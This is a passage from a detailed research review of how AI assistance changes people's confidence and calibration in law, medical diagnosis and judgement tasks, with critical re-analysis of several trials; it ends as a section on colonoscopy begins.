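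*Beyond the Steeper Curve* builds on these results to propose a broader theory, "metacognitive decoupling", and rejects the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. The theory distinguishes four things that usually go together: the quality of what a person produces, their understanding, their opinion of their own ability, and the accuracy of that opinion. According to the theory, AI improves the product much more than the understanding, and people then judge themselves by the product, so their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

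In the law test, scores and self-estimates rose by nearly the same amount, which fits the middle step well, but the same pattern would appear if AI had no effect on people's self-knowledge. The last step is hard to refute because both a decline in calibration and no change would count as support for it. A diagram in the paper shows the gap between self-assessment and performance widening with AI, but the second study's control group contradicts this.

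The law-test studies didn't measure understanding either, because no one had to solve further problems without ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* takes its evidence on unaided performance from a tutoring experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students who practised with a standard GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on later tests without it. Such students could easily become overconfident about their unaided skill, but the scores alone don't show that they did.

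### When assistance leaves people underconfident

AI support can also lead to underconfidence. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for remembering information and for judging it. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people working alone. Those who handed judgement to the AI became overconfident, and those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

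The underconfident users may still have felt surer with support than without it. Suppose someone is 70% accurate and 70% confident alone, and support raises their accuracy to 85% and their confidence to 78%. Their confidence has risen, but it is now 7 points below their accuracy. An AI that helps a great deal can therefore make users underconfident simply because they don't notice how much it has helped.

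*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found that people underestimated their performance, among 704 who predicted their scores on a final six-question test. The group without AI scored 0.93 points higher than predicted, and the group that had AI with no further intervention scored 0.53 points higher. The differences between the study's five groups could easily be due to chance.

Discrimination was better than in the law test, with an average area under the curve of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. This difference could also be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 with AI to a gain of about 0.04. The estimates are imprecise partly because nearly half the people in each of these groups got every question right or every question wrong, so their confidence could not be compared between right and wrong answers.

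Together with the law test, these results show that AI does not always make people overestimate themselves. People got fewer than half of the law problems right on their own, and people often overestimate themselves on tests that hard, whatever help they have.

### Doctors with a certified language model

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a commercial language model with European approval for use in medical diagnosis. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients taken from published case reports. Each patient had a rare disease (Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis or familial Mediterranean fever). Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Each doctor listed up to three diagnoses with a probability for each, and half the doctors could then consult Prof. Valmed. According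 to Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, a copy of the trial's registration, the other half were to use conventional tools, and reviewers were not to know which group an answer came from.

In the group with Prof. Valmed, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% and average confidence from 39% to 57%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. On its own, this result looks as if a language model made doctors more overconfident, and MedPage Today introduces it that way.

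Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the control group's accuracy rose from 23.3% before the doctors consulted anything to 35.0% afterwards. The reported percentages are consistent with 28 correct diagnoses before and 42 after in each group, if the control group had 40 doctors and the other had 42. Confidence also rose in the control group, and it didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Looking things up seems to have raised doctors' confidence more than their accuracy, whichever source they used. Most of the image-reading studies of novices and experts lacked such a control group, and in many of them the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the AI.

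Doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds with conventional tools. They made about the same number of mistakes, with about the same confidence, either way. The trial therefore supports Yesil Science's warning that AI leads to faster mistakes, but not its warning that it leads to more confident ones.

The trial's researchers also report substantial over-reliance on Prof. Valmed and little under-reliance. Part of this imbalance arose because the AI's first choice, when it worked alone, was right 33% of the time, so doctors had about twice as many chances to follow wrong advice as to reject right advice. About two thirds of the doctors called the system trustworthy, which suggests that they didn't know how poorly it did on cases like these.

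The trial used only three cases, all rare diseases, so the doctors may have been far more overconfident than in their normal work, where their first idea is more often right. Average confidence also doesn't show discrimination, which is whether the doctors were more confident when they were right. The reported average of 57% could come from doctors who were 57% sure of every diagnosis, with no discrimination at all, or from doctors who were 90% sure when right and about 40% sure when wrong, whose confidence would be a very useful guide.

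Medical students have gained more from a language model in the same field. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. They must have corrected some of the model's mistakes or used it in ways that produced better answers. The doctors in ALLIANCE only matched Prof. Valmed's accuracy.

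### Explanations that mislead

Trials in which researchers plant mistakes in the AI's advice test confidence more directly, because the researchers know which advice users should doubt. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions.

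Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 novice medical students and compared correct AI explanations, misleading ones and no explanation. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly improve it. With misleading explanations, students' confidence didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

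Teng and colleagues call this a lack of calibration, but they describe a lack of discrimination. This matters for safety because a student who has learned a false explanation can't use a feeling of doubt to find the error. An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises, suggests one reason. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

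Even an ideal user's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones less well on cases where the advice is wrong. By the earlier odds calculation, when an AI that is right 80% of the time gets a two-answer question wrong, a student who was 90% sure of the right answer should fall to 69%, and a student who was 70% sure of the wrong one should rise to 90%. The student who is wrong ends up more confident than the one who is right, though both responded correctly to the evidence they had. Poor discrimination among misled users therefore doesn't prove that they were careless. To find out how useful users' confidence is in practice, researchers would have to score it over a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice.

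The evidence that misleading explanations reduced discrimination is also weaker than the evidence that they reduced accuracy. The trial found no link between confidence and correctness among students given misleading explanations, but that does not show the link was weaker there than in the other conditions. With 111 students in the whole trial, a modest link could have gone undetected. The same caution applies to Teng and colleagues' conclusion that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good, because it rests on a significant loss and a non-significant gain.

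### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu kept the AI the same and varied what doctors were told about responsibility. They analysed data from 96 Chinese doctors, 24 in each of four groups. One group read that the doctor bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that the doctor and the AI developer shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed. The control group had no responsibility rule.

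Each doctor worked through ten written cases as follows:

1. The doctor made a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
2. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, gave its diagnosis and reasons.
3. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor went straight to the next case.
4. If they differed, the doctor could revise the diagnosis, rate confidence again and submit a final answer.

Liu and Wu converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and scored each diagnosis as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They define calibration as the absolute difference between the rating and the score, so lower values are better. The last column below, which is not in their paper, adds the reported calibration value to the accuracy, for reasons explained after the table.

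| Group | Final accuracy | Reported calibration value | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 | 74% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 | 79% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 | 88% |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 | 76% |

The value of 0.040 is too small to be an average of the gaps in individual cases. Doctors in the dynamic group were wrong 28% of the time. Even if they had marked 7 for every right diagnosis, which gives a gap of zero, their confidence in the wrong ones would have had to average no more than 0.14, or less than 2 on the original scale, to produce that value. Such ratings would distinguish right from wrong diagnoses almost perfectly. By comparison, doctors who were 76% sure of every diagnosis would have an average gap of 0.39.

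Liu and Wu probably averaged each doctor's confidence and accuracy over the ten cases, then subtracted accuracy from confidence and kept the sign, which gives mean overconfidence. This calculation would explain why the standard deviation in the dynamic group (0.084) is twice the mean, which is common when some values are negative and others positive but unusual for absolute gaps of this kind. It also implies ordinary levels of confidence, between 5.5 and 6.3 on the seven-point scale (last column).

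Under this reading, doctors' accuracy in the dynamic group varied more (a standard deviation of 0.105) than the difference between their confidence and accuracy did. That is possible only if the more accurate doctors were also more confident, with a correlation of at least 0.6. Such a strong correlation is surprising in a group of 24 doctors with ten cases each, because luck has a large effect on their accuracy. The ratings for individual cases would show how the values were computed.

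If the values are mean overconfidence, the two main results have different explanations. The dynamic group's value was 11 points lower than the control group's, almost entirely because its accuracy was 12.5 points higher. The reminders may have helped doctors reach better diagnoses, but they hardly changed doctors' confidence. The clearest effect on confidence was in the equal-responsibility group, where it was about 14 points higher than in the control group. Accuracy in that group was about 10 points lower, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

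Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility made doctors less careful, but they didn't measure how careful doctors were. Some of the difference in confidence probably existed in the first ratings, after doctors had read the rule about responsibility but before the AI had answered, which makes the result harder to explain. Doctors rated their confidence a second time only when they disagreed with the AI, so the "final" confidence for every other case must be their first rating. If they disagreed on a third of cases, the second ratings alone would have to be about 41 points higher than in the control group to raise the overall average by 14 points, and the scale has little room for a difference that large.

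The trial also could not measure whether doctors became more confident when GPT-5.2 agreed with them, because it did not collect a second rating after agreement. In theory, this should be the largest effect. If doctors became too confident when GPT-5.2 confirmed their mistakes, their true final overconfidence was higher than the published values in all four groups.

The zero point of mean overconfidence depends on how the seven-point scale is converted, so the dynamic group's score of 0.040 doesn't establish that it was well calibrated. If Liu and Wu had really used absolute gaps for single cases, scores would have been better for doctors who exaggerated their confidence. A doctor with a 70% chance of being right has an expected gap of 0.42 when stating 70% confidence, but only 0.30 when claiming certainty.

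All four groups had the same AI, so none of these differences measures how GPT-5.2 affected doctors' confidence. The published values are also not enough to determine whether doctors were more confident in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones under any of the rules.

### Surer users and less informative confidence

Higher average confidence and poorer discrimination are different problems, and the trials support them to different degrees. In the law test, ChatGPT users were about 10 rating points more confident than people without AI, but they were also more accurate, and their overestimate was no larger than the control group's. Doctors in ALLIANCE became 18 points more confident after consulting Prof. Valmed, but conventional tools had a similar effect. Liu and Wu's equal-responsibility group probably became more confident without becoming more accurate, but because of the responsibility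 rule rather than the AI, which the control group also had.

The evidence for a loss of discrimination comes mainly from Teng and colleagues and applies only to misleading explanations. The law test, which was the most precise comparison, found almost no loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* found lower discrimination, but the difference could be due to chance.

Poor discrimination has the same consequences for users whether or not AI made it worse. In the second law-test study, people using ChatGPT got about seven of 20 answers wrong. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, an area under the curve of 0.62 means that someone who rechecked the ten answers they felt least sure of would find about four of the seven mistakes, compared with three or four if they picked ten answers at random. If these users lowered every rating by 18 points, their average confidence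 would match their accuracy, but they would still recheck the same ten answers.

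## Experiments that train or correct users' confidence

Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount wouldn't help users find their mistakes, but it could change what they do when an AI disagrees with them. Suppose a user feels 85% sure of one of two answers, but answers they give with that confidence are right only 67% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time gives the other answer. If the 85% were accurate, the user should keep their answer, but at 67% they should switch. In theory, better calibration should help users make better use of advice.

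It is hard to show that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions, because people who have it may also be more skilled or careful. Some researchers have therefore changed people's confidence using questions, bets, feedback, tutorials or the AI's display. If people chosen at random become better calibrated, and nothing else about them changes, any improvement in their decisions must come from the calibration. In practice, most of these methods also affect how well people do the task.

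### Calibrated users and their errors

Ma and colleagues first ran a study without training, in which 94 people each judged 20 incomes before and after seeing an AI's answer. When a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, their final answer was wrong more often if they had been confident in a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. Participants with larger calibration errors also under-relied on the AI more (correlation 0.40) and over-relied on it more (0.34).

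Differences in skill could explain both correlations. If two people are 75% confident in every answer, but one is right 75% of the time and the other only 60%, the less accurate person has a calibration error of 0.15, while the other has none. The less accurate person will probably also make more wrong final decisions. Ma and colleagues count every such decision as either over-reliance or under-reliance, so this person will seem worse at judging when to rely on the AI.

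Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, separated skill from calibration. They asked 732 people how likely it was that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Randomly chosen participants saw an AI's probability for some of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less so than the best, and participants knew this.

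AI helped people with low ability more. Among people of equal ability, those whose average confidence was close to their accuracy benefited more. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, presumably because they had the most errors to correct and were the least reluctant to defer to the AI. According to the journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, AI already narrows the gap between strong and weak performers, and would narrow it nearly twice as much if everyone were well calibrated. But that estimate assumes that people who became well calibrated would use the AI as people who were already well calibrated do.

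Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays. Their accuracy averaged 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from AI. This extra gain is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points, but it amounts to only about one more correct assessment in 200.

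The evidence for this link is fragile. It was strongest (0.81 points) among 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on their second look at a case, so some of their gain may have come from looking twice. When Martin used expected calibration error instead of the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, the link weakened to 0.36 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). Martin calls the results associations, since nobody had changed the radiologists' calibration.

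### Three ways to correct confidence

In their second study, Ma and colleagues compared three ways to improve calibration. They divided 241 people among these and a control group and had them judge incomes without AI.

- **Arguing the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, participants named features of the profile that favoured the other answer, and the most likely reason they might be wrong.
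- **Betting.** Participants had 200 coins, worth $1 in total, and could bet up to ten on each answer before rating their confidence.
- **Feedback.** Participants first judged 20 extra cases. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. At the end they saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. They then judged the main 20 cases without feedback.

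All three groups were more accurate than the control group, but only arguing the opposite and feedback reduced calibration error. Participants found arguing the opposite more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. People in the control group, who had the worst calibration, rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups with improved calibration did.

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because losing coins wasn't painful enough. The payment rule is another likely reason. Participants won as many coins as they bet if they were right and lost the same number if they were wrong, so the average gain from betting b coins with a probability p of being right is

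expected gain = b × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%, so someone who wants to win as many coins as possible should bet all ten whether they are 55% or 95% sure, and has no reason to work out which. A bonus based on the Brier score would have rewarded them for telling the two apart.

The gains in accuracy make it harder to isolate the effect of calibration. Arguing the opposite and betting didn't reveal any right answers, so they probably raised accuracy by making people think harder. The feedback group also had 20 extra cases to learn from. If any of these groups then used an AI better, it may be because they had become better at judging incomes.

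### Whether calibration training improved decisions

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study, in which 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then judged 20 incomes with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence.

The trained group had lower calibration error and higher accuracy, both before and after the advice. It also had less under-reliance, but no significant reduction in over-reliance. Part of the drop in under-reliance must come from the group's higher initial accuracy, because someone who already has the right answer can't go wrong by ignoring correct advice. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on just the cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

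Only the trained group's final accuracy was higher than the AI's. But the group's initial accuracy was already 78%, and its final accuracy wasn't significantly higher. The training therefore seems to have made people more accurate than this AI on their own, with little sign that they gained from its advice.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on over-reliance. Ma and colleagues chose the sample size to detect fairly large differences, of 0.6 standard deviations. The AI was wrong on only five of the 20 cases, so each person's over-reliance score depends on those five decisions, compared with 15 for under-reliance. If people went wrong on about half of the cases where the AI was wrong, the groups would have to differ by at least eight percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

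When they disagreed with the AI, people in the trained group chose the answer with the higher confidence more often than the untrained group did, which is the best sign that training changed how people used advice. Choosing this way reduced the trained group's errors on the 13 cases where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On the other seven cases, the trained group made more errors than the untrained group. In six of those seven, the AI was right but had low confidence.

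Such cases can occur even when the AI is well calibrated, as it was here: it was right on six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 60%. Ma and colleagues suggest also teaching people where the AI tends to make mistakes, which would give them something besides its confidence to judge by.

### A tutorial for people who misjudge themselves

Training might need to work differently for people who overrate themselves and people who underrate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial with 249 people who answered four-option logic questions. Participants answered six questions with AI advice, then four more, then another six. After each set of six, they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of every six.

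On the middle four questions, about half the participants had a tutorial that showed them the right answer and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The table compares the six questions before the tutorial with the six after it, for people whose first estimate was too low or too high.

| First estimate | Final accuracy | Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer after wrong advice |
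|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (37 people) | 73% → 55% | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |
| Too high (50 people) | 46% → 51% | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves and could harm those who had underrated themselves. The declines in the first row are statistically significant, but the improvements in the second row don't meet the researchers' strict threshold.

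Luck could produce the same pattern without any tutorial. Suppose everyone had a 57% chance of getting each question right, close to the average in the experiment, and estimated that they got four out of six right. Those who got five or six right would have underestimated themselves and averaged 86%, while those who got three or fewer would have overestimated themselves and averaged 41%. On the next six questions, both groups would average 57%. In the experiment, the two groups also moved towards the overall average from opposite sides.

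To rule this out, the researchers could have compared these people with others who had misjudged themselves by as much but had no tutorial. The experiment included 125 people without a tutorial, but the before-and-after tests cover only those who had one. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy on the last six questions between everyone with a tutorial and everyone without one (p = 0.12). They suggest that opposite effects on the two kinds of people cancelled out, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on either.

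Self-estimates do seem to have become more accurate after the tutorial. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But the researchers had left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error would probably have fallen even without the tutorial.

He and colleagues also report that, among people who had overrated themselves, better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy. This figure is misleading because they measure self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score. If someone's actual score rises by two and their estimate stays the same, their overestimate falls by two. Changes in accuracy and self-assessment would therefore be closely related even if nobody's view of their own ability had changed.

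The harm may have occurred because people saw the AI make mistakes during the tutorial and lost faith in it. Their trust ratings don't support this, since the average went from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People who learned they were better than they had thought may instead have become too sure of themselves. To test this, researchers would need to measure confidence in each answer as well as the total score.

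### Better calibration by copying the AI

Even when users become better calibrated, they may not be judging their own answers any better. Cau and Spano adapted the feedback method from Ma and colleagues in two studies of income judgments. In the first study, they called people overconfident if their average confidence was more than five percentage points above their accuracy. By this standard, 116 of 128 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

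Those labels are unreliable for individuals because each person made only 20 judgments. Someone whose true accuracy and average confidence were both 62%, for example, would score within five points of 62% only about a third of the time. But chance would make people look overconfident as often as underconfident, so it can't explain why so many were labeled overconfident and only one underconfident.

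In the second study, 159 people completed 20 judgments with feedback and saw a summary of their calibration. They then made 20 more judgments under one of three conditions, with 53 people in each:

- People without AI didn't improve. Their accuracy was 62.3% during feedback and 60.4% afterwards, and their calibration error did not fall.
- People who answered first and then saw the AI's answer went from 62.9% to 70.3%. Their calibration error was also 0.079 lower than that of people without AI.
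- People with "personalised" AI went from 60.7% to 67.1%. Most of them saw the AI's answer immediately when it was confident, but only after answering themselves when it was hesitant. Their calibration wasn't significantly better than that of people without AI.

The lack of improvement without AI seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that feedback reduced calibration error. However, they compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. In Cau and Spano's study, everyone received feedback, and the researchers compared two different sets of cases. People may have learned quickly during the feedback phase, or harder later cases may have hidden an improvement.

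The improvement with AI came largely from copying its answers. Among people who had been overconfident during feedback and then saw the AI's answer after giving their own, the final answer matched the AI's 88% of the time. When the AI was wrong, these people were wrong 86% of the time. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have had a calibration error near zero while repeating all of its mistakes.

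Cau and Spano also asked whether personality affects calibration. People who enjoy demanding thinking predicted scores for themselves about seven percentage points higher than other participants predicted for themselves, but they were no more accurate. People who scored high on open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to weigh evidence against their own view, were more accurate in the second study and rejected less of the AI's correct advice. Neither trait had a clear effect on calibration error during feedback, so a personality questionnaire wouldn't be a good way to select calibrated users.

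### One AI shown in three ways

The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* removed the AI before testing people, so that they couldn't seem well calibrated just by copying it. The 300 participants were novices who had to judge the probability that each white blood cell was a blast. After studying 40 examples, they went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each.
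2. They judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each, but not the right answer.
3. They judged new cells with neither answers nor AI. The researchers analysed their first judgments of 120 of these.

In the second phase, everyone saw the same AI and knew that it was about 94% accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three displays. The first showed the AI's original percentages, which were much too cautious because the AI had learned to reproduce the average judgments of skilled people, so its percentages reflected human doubt. The second showed percentages corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, and more than 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third showed only the answer, "blast" or "non-blast".

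| Display | Display's calibration error | Participants' calibration error, phase 1 → phase 3 | Change in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 → 0.041 | +3.8 points |
| Corrected | 0.005 | 0.062 → almost unchanged | +3.0 points |
| Answer only | Not applicable | 0.067 → almost unchanged | +2.6 points |

The errors in the table are average squared gaps between stated probability and actual frequency (the reliability part of the Brier score). An error of 0.063 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, and 0.041 to about 20. Only the cautious display reduced the error, and the improvement was clearly larger than in either of the other groups. Accuracy started near 70% and rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

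At first, participants used extreme probabilities far too often, with almost half of their answers at most 10% or at least 90%. Using the usual formula, the group that later saw the cautious display began with an average Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. By the last phase, their score was about 0.22. When they said 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time at the start and about 77% of the time in the last phase.

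Neither practice nor the AI's accuracy can explain the difference between groups, because all three judged the same number of cells, saw the same number of right answers and had an equally accurate AI. People most likely adopted the general level of certainty they saw, much as participants in the income experiment by Li and colleagues moved towards the AI's confidence. The confidence of an AI that is right 94% of the time is a poor guide to how confident people should be when they are right about 70% of the time.

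### More cautious, or better at spotting hard cells?

People could have become better calibrated by lowering their confidence in every answer, or by learning which cells are hard and being less confident about those. The second would be more useful, but accuracy alone can't show whether it happened, because a person can learn that a cell is hard without changing their answer.

Hegeman and colleagues therefore corrected each person's probabilities with the log-odds curve, separately for the first and last phases. The correction replaces each stated probability with the frequency that the curve predicts for it. An invented example shows what this reveals about someone who is always right on 70% of cells:

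| Person's behaviour | Stated confidence | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% on every cell | 70% on every cell |
| After becoming more cautious | 70% on every cell | 70% on every cell |
| After learning which cells are hard | 85% on easy cells, 55% on hard ones | 85% on easy cells, 55% on hard ones |

The corrected figures stay the same if the person only becomes more cautious, but they spread out if the person learns which cells are hard, even if the person's accuracy is still 70%. The researchers looked for spread in which the probabilities move further apart while their average stays the same. Probabilities with more of this spread are at least as useful for any decision, no matter how serious each kind of mistake is.

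The corrected probabilities spread out only slightly, and about equally in all three groups. People who saw percentages for each cell had therefore learned no more about which cells were hard than people who saw only answers. People who saw the cautious display seem to have learned to be more cautious overall.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance and compared the groups by looking at graphs, without a statistical test. A separate measure of how well people's probabilities distinguished blasts from other cells improved a little more with the cautious display than with the others, but the differences could be zero. The data therefore don't rule out that people learned a little about individual cells.

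The experiment also ended before participants could use their improved calibration to decide when to take advice. A further phase could have been a good test of whether calibration improves decisions, because the groups ended with similar accuracy but different calibration. That phase would have needed a new AI, since the displays may have changed how much people trusted the old one.

### The best display for learning or for deciding

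A display that teaches people caution can mislead them about the AI. Suppose the AI says 75% for a group of cells on which it is actually right 95% of the time, and a doctor is 80% sure of the opposite answer. If the doctor believes the 75%, the odds calculation favours keeping their own answer. With the accurate 95%, it favours switching, and the AI's answer would be right about 83% of the time. (This assumes that the doctor is well calibrated and makes errors independently of the AI.)

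Hegeman and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made better decisions with AI when its stated confidence was more extreme. Users may therefore need to see the AI's real certainty while they have its help, or even an exaggerated version to overcome their reluctance to take advice. If they will later have to work alone, they may learn more from an AI that expresses about as much doubt as they should.

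The right amount of doubt to display depends on the learner. The cautious display helped novices who used extreme probabilities too often, but it could make an underconfident person worse. An expert who is right 94% of the time would have good reason to use probabilities as extreme as those in the corrected display. The researchers propose adjusting the display to each learner's current ability, but they tested only one AI, one task and one session, so it isn't known how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to other decisions.

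They also say that developers shouldn't secretly misreport an AI's certainty, and should keep the accurate probability available and clearly label any version they alter for teaching. A training program could show students tempered percentages, labelled as such, then switch to the accurate ones for real patients. But people may be less inclined to copy caution that they know is artificial, and testing this would require an experiment with labelled displays.

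## Surveys, reviews and evidence from working practice

In most experiments on confidence, researchers choose the cases and nobody is harmed by a wrong answer. At work, people decide for themselves when to use an AI, their mistakes have consequences, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. Surveys, reviews and hospital records reflect more of these conditions, but they rarely show both how sure someone was of a decision and whether it was correct.

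### What workers remember

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported thinking critically about 59% of them, for instance by checking facts elsewhere or testing code. They also gave three confidence ratings per task, each from 1 to 5. The last column below shows what one extra point would mean for someone who otherwise had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking.

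| Confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking, per extra point | Chance, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | × 0.50 | 43% |
| Their own ability to do it without AI | × 1.30 | 66% |
| Their own ability to evaluate the AI's output | × 1.36 | 67% |

Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself had opposite associations with critical thinking. General trust in AI had almost no association with it once the analysis included the ratings for each task. Lee and colleagues suggest that these ratings may already capture what trust would have explained.

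People who are confident in an AI may check its work less, but checking less could also keep them confident, because they would find fewer of its mistakes. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation.

The survey can't show whether people's confidence was calibrated, because nobody scored the work. Suppose two people rate the AI 5 out of 5 and skip the checks. One is correcting grammar, where the AI is right 99% of the time, and the other is looking up court cases, where it is right 60% of the time. Their survey answers would be identical, although only the first has good reason to be so confident. Scoring the work wouldn't have been enough either, because people rated ability rather than particular answers.

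Participants also rated tasks they had already finished, so a good or bad result may have changed how confident they remembered being. Their reports of effort are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort in using the AI with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were satisfied with its answer.

The written answers are more informative about how people discover mistakes. Among the participants, 125 described checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. But 58 described obstacles to checking, such as not knowing the subject well enough. A programmer may learn within seconds that an answer is wrong, but someone who requests a translation into a language they can't read may never find out, so they have little chance to learn how much confidence is justified.

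A survey could come closer to measuring calibration by asking people for the probability that one current decision is right, then contacting them again once they know the outcome.

### What medical studies measure

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirty-three measured performance, such as diagnostic accuracy. Only eight measured clinicians' confidence, a count that includes both confidence in the AI and confidence in decisions made with its help. Two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

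According to the review, wrong advice made clinicians less confident in their decisions in two studies, one on chest X-rays and one on heart recordings, but not in a third study on choosing antidepressants. This might be because doctors can look at an X-ray again when they doubt the advice, but can't immediately see whether an antidepressant will work. With only three studies, though, the difference could have many other causes.

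Jackson and colleagues treat the loss of confidence as a sign that clinicians have some resilience to bad advice. Confidence can also fall when clinicians don't recognise that the advice is bad. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors on two-answer questions are independent. Multiplying the odds gives the doctor 92% confidence when the AI agrees and 57% when it disagrees. Wrong advice contradicts this doctor more often than right advice does, so average confidence would be 64% after wrong advice and 85% after right advice. The doctor would keep their own answer every time and be right 80% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong.

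A fall in confidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy changed. In the eardrum experiment, wrong advice made participants much less accurate but hardly less confident.

The review also found few counterparts in medicine to the experimental work on confidence. Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's displayed certainty was high. None of the 45 gave clinicians feedback on their own performance, and only one followed their decisions over time.

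The minimum of 30 clinicians helps with comparisons between people, but it excludes smaller studies in which each clinician makes the hundreds of decisions needed for discrimination scores. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 studies at the final screening stage for having too few participants.

Confidence may be more common as an outcome in research on skin cancer. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that reported more than an AI's technical performance. In 28 of them, the outcomes concerned the diagnostic process or people's experience of it. This category includes diagnostic confidence, trust, acceptance and time saved, so fewer than 28 studies may have measured confidence.

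Five of the 33 studies reported clinical or prognostic outcomes, and four of those were about predicting the course of the disease. Only one observed a change in how doctors treated patients. With AI, the doctors removed 84 of 190 harmless moles instead of 104, and they still caught every melanoma.

The 33 studies are also a selected group, because Ocker-Serger and colleagues excluded 389 publications that reported only technical performance. With those included, studies that reported any outcome about process or experience make up about 7% of the total.

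Higher confidence doesn't show that care has improved. In the melanoma experiment, one of the 33 studies, explanations raised dermatologists' confidence by 12.3%, but the dermatologists were no more accurate than with ordinary AI advice. The extra confidence could benefit patients if it spared them an unnecessary biopsy, but it could harm them if it stopped a doctor from investigating a melanoma.

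### Colonoscopy, where a laboratory checks the answer

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas where researchers have recorded doctors' confidence during real examinations and then checked the diagnosis. Doctors often find polyps, small growths in the bowel, and judge by appearance whether each one could become cancerous. A laboratory can then examine the tissue and provide a reliable answer.

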